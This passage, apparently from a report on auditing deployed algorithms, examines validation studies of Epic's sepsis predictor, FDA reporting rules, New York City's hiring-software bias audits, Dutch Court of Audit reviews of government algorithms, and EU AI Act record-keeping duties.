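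Part of the drop occurs simply because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. To estimate this effect, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they discarded the later scores, while Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The study covers one medical centre, and an order is only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking. But the results give evaluators a good reason to ask when staff first acted, as well as when sepsis began.

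According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

### The second version

By then Epic had replaced the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared. Hospitals received it in 2022. The new version can be trained on data from a hospital's own patients, and it uses an international definition called Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

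*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. The updated model's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so Epic appears to have fixed most of the timing problem.

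False alarms remain common. With alerts set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The score threshold for catching 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded them because the new version's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the evaluator counts them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

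Staff at these hospitals could see the alerts, which may have made the predictor look more accurate than it was. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only after staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was installed, which suggests that this effect was small. But the old version had already been sending alerts, so they had no alert-free period for comparison.

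Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They also tested the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 2,366 to 5,832 of the 198,494 visits involved sepsis, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and 5.9% to 11.4% of alerts were correct at a balanced setting. The AUC barely fell when they excluded scores that followed an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, but under Sepsis-3 it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test.

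This time, the hospitals measured an AUC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported under Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain the close match.

Results also depend on whether a study counts patients or scores. Most studies judge each stay by its highest score, but staff receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured performance both ways for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per score. The share of correct alerts was 14.5% per patient but 4% per score, which means 24 false alarms for every correct alert. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, more useful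 alerts.

These hospitals used the version without local training, so hospitals that train it locally may get better results. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted individual scores over a 12-hour window and found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85.

### Accuracy and patient benefit

An accurate warning helps only if it leads staff to treat the patient sooner. The recent studies measure how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether it saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study of Epic's model that suggests better outcomes, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They warn that the study identified cases from billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis will also record milder cases. The death rate could then fall even if no additional patients survived.

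The Sepsis-3 definition may also date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, recommended antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition. At two of the four health systems in the large 2026 study, the typical correct alert came less than 5 hours before that point.

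To show that the alerts help patients, a hospital would have to compare similar patients treated with and without them, ideally by choosing at random which wards receive alerts. It would need to record when each patient received antibiotics and whether they survived.

### What device makers must report to the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Under its medical device reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer must report within 30 days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline shortens to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer,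 and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

These reports would probably not have revealed what the Michigan researchers found. When a model fails to flag a patient, staff see nothing unusual, and if the patient later dies, they may blame the infection. A false alarm wastes time but seldom causes an injury that anyone would report. Software can also perform poorly on a hospital's patients without malfunctioning. Like the federal crash reports, these reports also lack a measure of exposure.

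Evidence from before and after sale is also limited. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. It asks how companies and hospitals measure performance in use, which data they rely on, and what decline should prompt further review. The consultation closed in December 2025 and proposed no new duties.

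In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covered monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency then included AI in its guidance plans for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a new contract for a system to track AI devices in use. None of these steps requires a manufacturer to measure its device's accuracy after sale.

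### Whether the rules covered Epic's tool

Epic released the first version without FDA review. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that law. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excluded software is exempt from the FDA's device rules both before and after sale.

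It is less clear whether a sepsis alert qualifies for the exclusion. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, which seemed to include sepsis alerts. The 2026 version removed most of that wording, though National Law Review found that it remains in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the old position still holds, because the new guidance classifies software that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours as a device. CITI Program, a training provider, also lists sepsis alerts among device functions.

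The FDA has authorised at least one other sepsis predictor, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, so it treats some of these tools as devices. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 for it on patients outside the development group. Epic must report the deaths, injuries and malfunctions covered by the rule only if its model is also a device. Otherwise, hospitals have to find the model's failures in their own records.

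## Hiring software in New York City: audits built on data employers supply

An employer that screens job applicants with software can't check whether it was right to reject someone, because it never sees that person work. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, addresses the narrower question of how often such software favours one sex or racial group over another, and requires employers to publish the figures. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The data for the audits come mostly from the employers and their software suppliers.

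### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same product while the law covers only one of them. A tool that sorts CVs at the first stage is covered even if people make the final choice.

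An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it at least once a year. The auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or hold a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The employer then posts a summary on its website with:

- the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each group and the share who succeeded
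- the impact ratio for each group
- the number of people whose sex or race was unknown

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and can do so on their website, in the job posting, or by email or mail. Applicants can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data comes from, and the employer has 30 days to answer, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

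Employers don't have to publish the full audit, the jobs it covered, the software version or the score an applicant needed to get an interview. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the most successful group's:

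impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

In one of the department's worked examples, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the women's ratio is 0.98. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women, but they don't have to examine age or disability.

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The federal government now opposes claims based on unequal effects alone. But *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and joined by New York's attorney general, maintains that state laws still forbid such effects when they are unjustified. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores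 applicants for "culture fit" and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other laws.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

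The ratio also can't show whether a tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law, a separate question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. To answer that question, an evaluator would need records of how well recruits did their jobs, ideally including some hired despite low scores, but Local Law 144 doesn't require such an evaluation or the records for it.

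### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, employer A's results favour men and employer B's favour women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 200 of 800 (25%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 1.2 |
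| Pooled | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.0 |

The two disparities cancel out in the pooled data. Employer A can post the pooled ratio of 1.0 if it gave the auditor its own data, and a woman who applies there cannot learn that its real ratio is 0.6. To find the problem, an evaluator needs employer A's four numbers separately from the pooled data.

The same thing can happen inside one company if the tool favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

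The rules on borrowed data depend on how long the employer has used the tool. "Test data" means any data that did not come from real use of the tool.

| Employer's position | Other employers' data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too little data for a statistically significant audit | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Allowed |
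| Has enough data of its own | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Not allowed |

The rules don't specify how many applicants a statistically significant audit needs. An employer that uses test data must explain why and describe where the data came from.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits, published in 44 reports, that the team could find up to early November 2024. Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. Some of the test data was useless for showing how a tool treats people. One audit, for example, used scores from a random number generator. The reports based on real applicants often didn't make clear how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the supplier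 HireVue appeared to share some results, possibly because data from several employers had been pooled.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

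highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The department's first example has 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall from 47% to 39% and their impact ratio from 0.98 to 0.81. The effect is larger for small groups. The 119 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants have an impact ratio of 0.85, but adding the 250 to their group could put it anywhere from 0.27 to 1.58.

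Of the real audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Among audits that reported how many, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this method. The researchers acknowledge that these applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed the applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. An evaluator could narrow the range further with the selection rate among applicants of unknown sex or race, which employers don't have to publish.

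### The search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

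Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with openings in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and confirming each one requires a different record.

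| Possible reason | Breach? | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No | A list of its hiring software |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered | The same list, with how each tool is used |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Depends on how it uses the tool | Evidence of how much weight recruiters give the output |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool | The date of first use |
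| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the tool is covered | The audit |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit must still be public | Copies of the notices |
| It posted the documents where few people look | Possibly, since they must be conspicuous | The web address and posting date |

The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing document means the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply. They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers used covered tools, just as crash totals don't give a crash rate without mileage. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

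The published audits may also look better than the unpublished ones. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before Wright and colleagues began their study, and auditors told other researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios they examined were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger sample, found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits, which is compatible with the first result because each audit contains many ratios.

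### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test complaints by phone to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

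*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. It also reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

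Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union compiled lists of employers that had already posted audits, and the department took the 32 companies it reviewed from those lists. The review therefore provides little evidence about employers that had posted nothing.

Six months earlier, the department's commissioner had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and applicants may not know that software assessed them.

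### What the city has done since

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could.

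Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

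The city's other steps have had little to do with private employers' software. In February the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, but its announcement, *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026), was about predatory practices. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect only the city's own employees. In August, a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main news about Local Law 144.

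### The case for a narrow statistic

The impact ratio takes little work to calculate, because the auditor needs only counts of applicants and doesn't have to inspect the software. It also keeps applicants' CVs and individual scores private. More detailed tables could reveal individual results. The department's "culture fit" example includes only four Pacific Islander men, so a published rate of 0% or 100% would show how each of them had done.

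Employers' results are also hard to compare because many audits misapply the standard formula. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 54% contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the most successful one. The researchers could spot these errors, and calculate the effect of missing data, only because the law requires employers to publish the underlying counts.

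Wright and colleagues see some value in the law despite its flaws. They think its most likely benefit is making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

Many of the gaps could be closed without publishing more about applicants. An employer could privately give the department separate counts for each job and the cut-off score it used, and the department could then see employer A's ratio of 0.6. Experiments on fairness audits have begun to test how much more data an auditor needs. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish all the audits in one place. A register would still miss employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them, so Wright and colleagues would extend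 it to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

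## Dutch government algorithms: auditors with a legal right to the files

Dutch law entitles the Netherlands Court of Audit to examine the records of the public bodies it audits. Its reviews can therefore start from those records, whereas New York City reviewed only employers that had already posted an audit. Since 2021 the court has studied the algorithms that ministries and agencies use to pay benefits, send fines and predict crime. In several cases, the agency didn't know whether its algorithm worked.

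### The Court's powers

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) is independent of the government. It has "unique and special powers to audit", according to slides from eu-LISA (2024), an EU agency that runs large IT systems. Every year it examines whether each ministry's policies achieved the intended results, whether the ministry is well run, and whether it followed financial rules. Parliament can't formally release ministers from responsibility for a year's accounts until it receives the Court's approval of the national accounts (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, 2026).

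The Court also audits public bodies outside the ministries, such as the police and the agency that pays state pensions. When it finds a fault in an algorithm, it recommends a remedy, and ministers and agencies decide how to respond.

### The assessment framework

*Understanding algorithms* (2021), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), introduced a framework for judging algorithms. The Court had developed it with many public bodies because the government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms. The Court's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report on an audit of nine algorithms, sets out the framework's 63 questions, each tied to a risk. The Court asked every agency to explain how it limited each risk and support the explanation with documents.

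| Part | Typical questions | Records that help to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | What is the algorithm for, and does anyone check that it still does it? | Written purpose, quality targets, dated risk assessments, supplier contracts, monitoring reports |
| Model and data | Does the software process every case correctly, without bias against some groups? | Design documents, comparisons of inputs with outputs, test results, outcomes by group |
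| Privacy | Does the agency use only the personal data it needs? | Register of data processing, privacy impact assessment, public privacy policy |
| IT controls | Who can change the algorithm, and who has done so? | Lists of access rights, logs, approvals of changes, backups |
| Ethics | Can a person review a decision, and can the agency explain it? | Records from the other four parts, and letters explaining decisions |

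The Court covers ethics by linking questions in the other parts to four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and transparency. The ethics part has no questions of its own.

At least two auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using documents, interviews and what they observe during the interviews. They then rate the remaining risk. An ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduces it, and an algorithm fails if it has even one high risk on an important point. Agencies can respond with more evidence before the Court decides. The Court removed a finding that one agency had no public privacy policy after the agency proved that it had one.

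A pass means the agency manages its risks well, but it doesn't prove the algorithm gives the right answers. For example, the agency that collects traffic fines passed partly because it had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on service quality and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. To learn how often fines go to the wrong person, an evaluator would also need the number of fines sent and the number that turned out to be misaddressed.

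### The nine algorithms

The Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought were most likely to be misused. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies, and every algorithm had to be in use. This last condition excluded a notorious model that selected benefit claims for manual checks, which the government had stopped using in 2020. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Because the Court looked for risky cases, its results don't show how common the problems are across government.

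The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps to judge medical fitness to drive | Passed | None |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Passed | None |
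| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments to check | Passed | None |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts claims for COVID-19 business support by risk | Failed | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses claims for rent benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses claims for state pensions | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed | Bias checks, privacy, IT controls |
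| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Supplier agreements, IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Supplier agreements, bias checks, privacy, IT controls |

The six organisations that failed couldn't tell whether only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Benefits department replied that the general controls on its computer systems also covered the algorithm, but the Court wanted controls specific to each algorithm. The department's system calculates €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

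Agencies also tended to treat a lack of error messages as proof that the software had processed every case, but an application can disappear without triggering an error. To find missing applications, an evaluator has to compare the list of applications received with the list of decisions, as in the refund example.

### The passport photo checker

The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of its photo checker. Its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office didn't know which features of a photo the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. The Court could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often. The Court had a legal right to the office's files, but the office didn't have the information itself.

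*Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), a letter from the interior ministry, contains the office's reply. The office had completed the missing privacy assessment and set requirements for the supplier, which could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. The office also pointed out that a person always makes the final decision and that nobody had complained about the tool. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because someone whose photo fails may just have another one taken. It would be more useful to have people judge a varied set of photos and compare their decisions with the software's for each group.

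The government's public Algorithm Register has an entry for what appears to be the same tool, titled *Checking proportions of passport photo for a travel document*. The entry dates the tool to 2016. In June 2024, its impact assessment field was still blank, two years after the office said it had completed an assessment.

### COVID-19 support for businesses

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used a risk model to sort claims from businesses that had lost income during the pandemic. The model compared each claim with other government data, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk claims automatically, and the money arrived within five days. An official examined the others, so the software never rejected a claim by itself.

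The agency used its experience with earlier claims to improve the model, but it hadn't analyzed how the support it granted differed from what businesses had claimed. The Court therefore couldn't tell whether the agency was right to approve or reject claims. But according to the agency's reply in the letter from Ministerie van BZK, the Court had rated its controls on governance and on data and model as fully effective. So an agency can do well on most of the framework without showing that its decisions are correct.

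The agency could have found out by checking a random sample of automatically approved claims by hand. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 would give 95% confidence that at most about 1% of approvals were wrong.

### The police forecasts

The police used the Crime Anticipation System to forecast crime by area from past records. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will probably record more crime there, and the software may then send them back. The police hadn't checked for this bias or carried out a privacy assessment. They had also collected nationality data that the system didn't use.

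The police rejected the Court's approach. They argued that the system made forecasts about areas rather than individuals, so the risk was low, and that the Court had applied the wrong privacy law. They also said that officers always reviewed the forecasts. However, officers can't detect bias in the underlying crime records by reviewing each forecast unless they have other data to compare the records with. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

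The minister responsible for digital policy asked experts in the organisations and their ministries whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the agencies fixed the faults. She concluded from their answers that the algorithms could. The police have since discontinued the forecasting system, according to a headline linked from NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024).

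### The American framework

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI framework in 2021 that puts more weight on results than the Dutch one. Under the framework, an agency should show that its system's performance is consistent with the objectives of the programme it serves. The agency should also decide in advance how much drift, or change over time, it will accept in the data the system receives or in the model's performance.

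The Dutch framework also includes questions about performance measures and whether the agency monitors the algorithm's output, but none about a limit on drift. With such a limit, an agency knows when to act. Suppose the Enterprise Agency had found that 2% of automatic approvals were wrong at launch and had set a limit of 3%. If 50 of 1,000 approvals in a later sample were wrong, the error rate would be 5%. Even with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, that would be over the limit, and the agency would have to investigate. Without the measurement at launch, it couldn't tell whether the model had become worse.

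### The 2024 survey

In 2024 the Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. It counted only software that learns from data, which excluded many of the simple algorithms in the 2022 audit. All 70 responded, whereas most of the employers that researchers emailed about New York's hiring law did not.

The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reports 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments in progress, 141 had ended and 5 were of unknown status. The organisations didn't know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) met expectations. The share was 72% for experiments in progress, which is less surprising because many were at an early stage.

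The organisations reported these figures themselves, and the Court didn't check them. An organisation could say that a system met expectations without having measured anything, so the share of systems without good evidence may be higher than 35%.

Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the Algorithm Register. This percentage understates how complete the register was, because the 433 include experiments and abandoned systems, and not every system had to be registered. Even if all 22 were in use, though, the register would have covered only 18% of the 120 systems in use. People without the Court's powers depend on such public sources to learn that a system exists.

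The organisations had documented a risk assessment for 132 of the 287 systems in use or under trial (46%). They classed 30 of the 287 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and a third of those 30 had no risk assessment. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) warns that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower risk class because it brings fewer duties. Three organisations each put their fingerprint-comparison systems in a different class, although they may have used the systems for different purposes.

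Registration has improved slowly. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), called for registration to become mandatory for government bodies. A month later, the cabinet acknowledged that progress was still insufficient, according to a summary of its *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

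### Records that nobody made

The Court audited more algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and in May 2026 it reported on iTrechter, a police system that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The software compares passing cars with profiles of criminal behaviour and reports a "hit" when one matches. Officers decide whether to follow up, and they need more than a single hit to use their police powers.

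The Court tested iTrechter against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, which can run for at most a year. But the police hadn't carried out the legally required privacy assessment, and their approval form had no question about indirect discrimination.

The police consider tools like iTrechter very valuable. The Algemene Rekenkamer could not test this claim for the motorway team it studied. The police didn't record what the team's hits led to, so nobody could say how many hits officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. The Rekenkamer noted that this was not general practice in the police.

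Even a record of every stop would leave some uncertainty. Suppose the software produces 1,000 hits, and officers stop 100 of the cars and find evidence of a crime in 30. The success rate is 30% for the stops, but for all the hits it could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, because nobody knows what was in the other 900 cars. To find out whether the software helps, an evaluator would also need results from similar cars that officers stopped without a hit. If 30% of those stops also succeeded, the hits would not have helped officers choose which cars to stop.

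Agencies can create some missing records after an auditor asks for them. The identity office wrote its privacy assessment in response to the 2022 audit, and the Enterprise Agency could have rechecked old claims if it had kept the files. But the police can't reconstruct the result of a stop that nobody wrote down. Court files could reveal some successful stops that led to prosecutions, but would omit the drivers whom officers stopped for no good reason.

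To measure iTrechter's results, the police would have to record, for each hit, which profile produced it, whether officers stopped the car and what they found. The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but these might not be enough, because a software log can record the hit without recording what officers found.

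## The EU AI Act: documentation, logs and monitoring of high-risk systems

The Dutch police couldn't show whether iTrechter helped them because officers hadn't recorded what its hits led to. The EU's AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) could prevent some such gaps. It specifies in advance which records companies must make about high-risk AI systems, how long they must keep them and which authorities may see them. Most of these duties won't apply until December 2027 or later.

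The Act calls developers "providers" and operators "deployers". Its most detailed rules on records cover high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems for certain sensitive uses (Annex III). The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring for loans as examples of high-risk uses.

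A developer whose system is on the Annex III list can decide that it poses too little risk to count as high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must then document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. New York employers leave no such record when they decide that the hiring law doesn't cover them. Credit-scoring systems can't use the EU exemption because they profile individuals.

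### Records from before the sale

The developer first states the system's intended purpose, meaning what the developer intends it to be used for and under what conditions. This is the main boundary against which an evaluator can later judge the system. Both the manual and sales material count as statements of this purpose, so a developer that advertises a tool for mortgages would struggle to argue later that it was meant only for phone contracts.

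Before the system goes on sale, Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the purpose, the versions and the main design choices, including what the system optimises
- the origin of the training data and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it
- signed and dated test reports
- the expected accuracy, overall and for the groups of people on whom operators will use the system
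- known risks, and the arrangements for human oversight
- changes over the system's life
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the developer assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to read these documents before the sale.

Article 13 requires developers to give operators instructions that cover the system's purpose, expected accuracy, known limitations, required input data, and how to collect and interpret its logs. For most Annex III uses, the developer must also put the instructions in the public database, so a journalist could check a lender's practice against them.

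A bank that adapts a general chatbot to score borrowers counts as the developer under the Act and must produce all this itself. From December 2027, the chatbot's original developer must help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### Records from use

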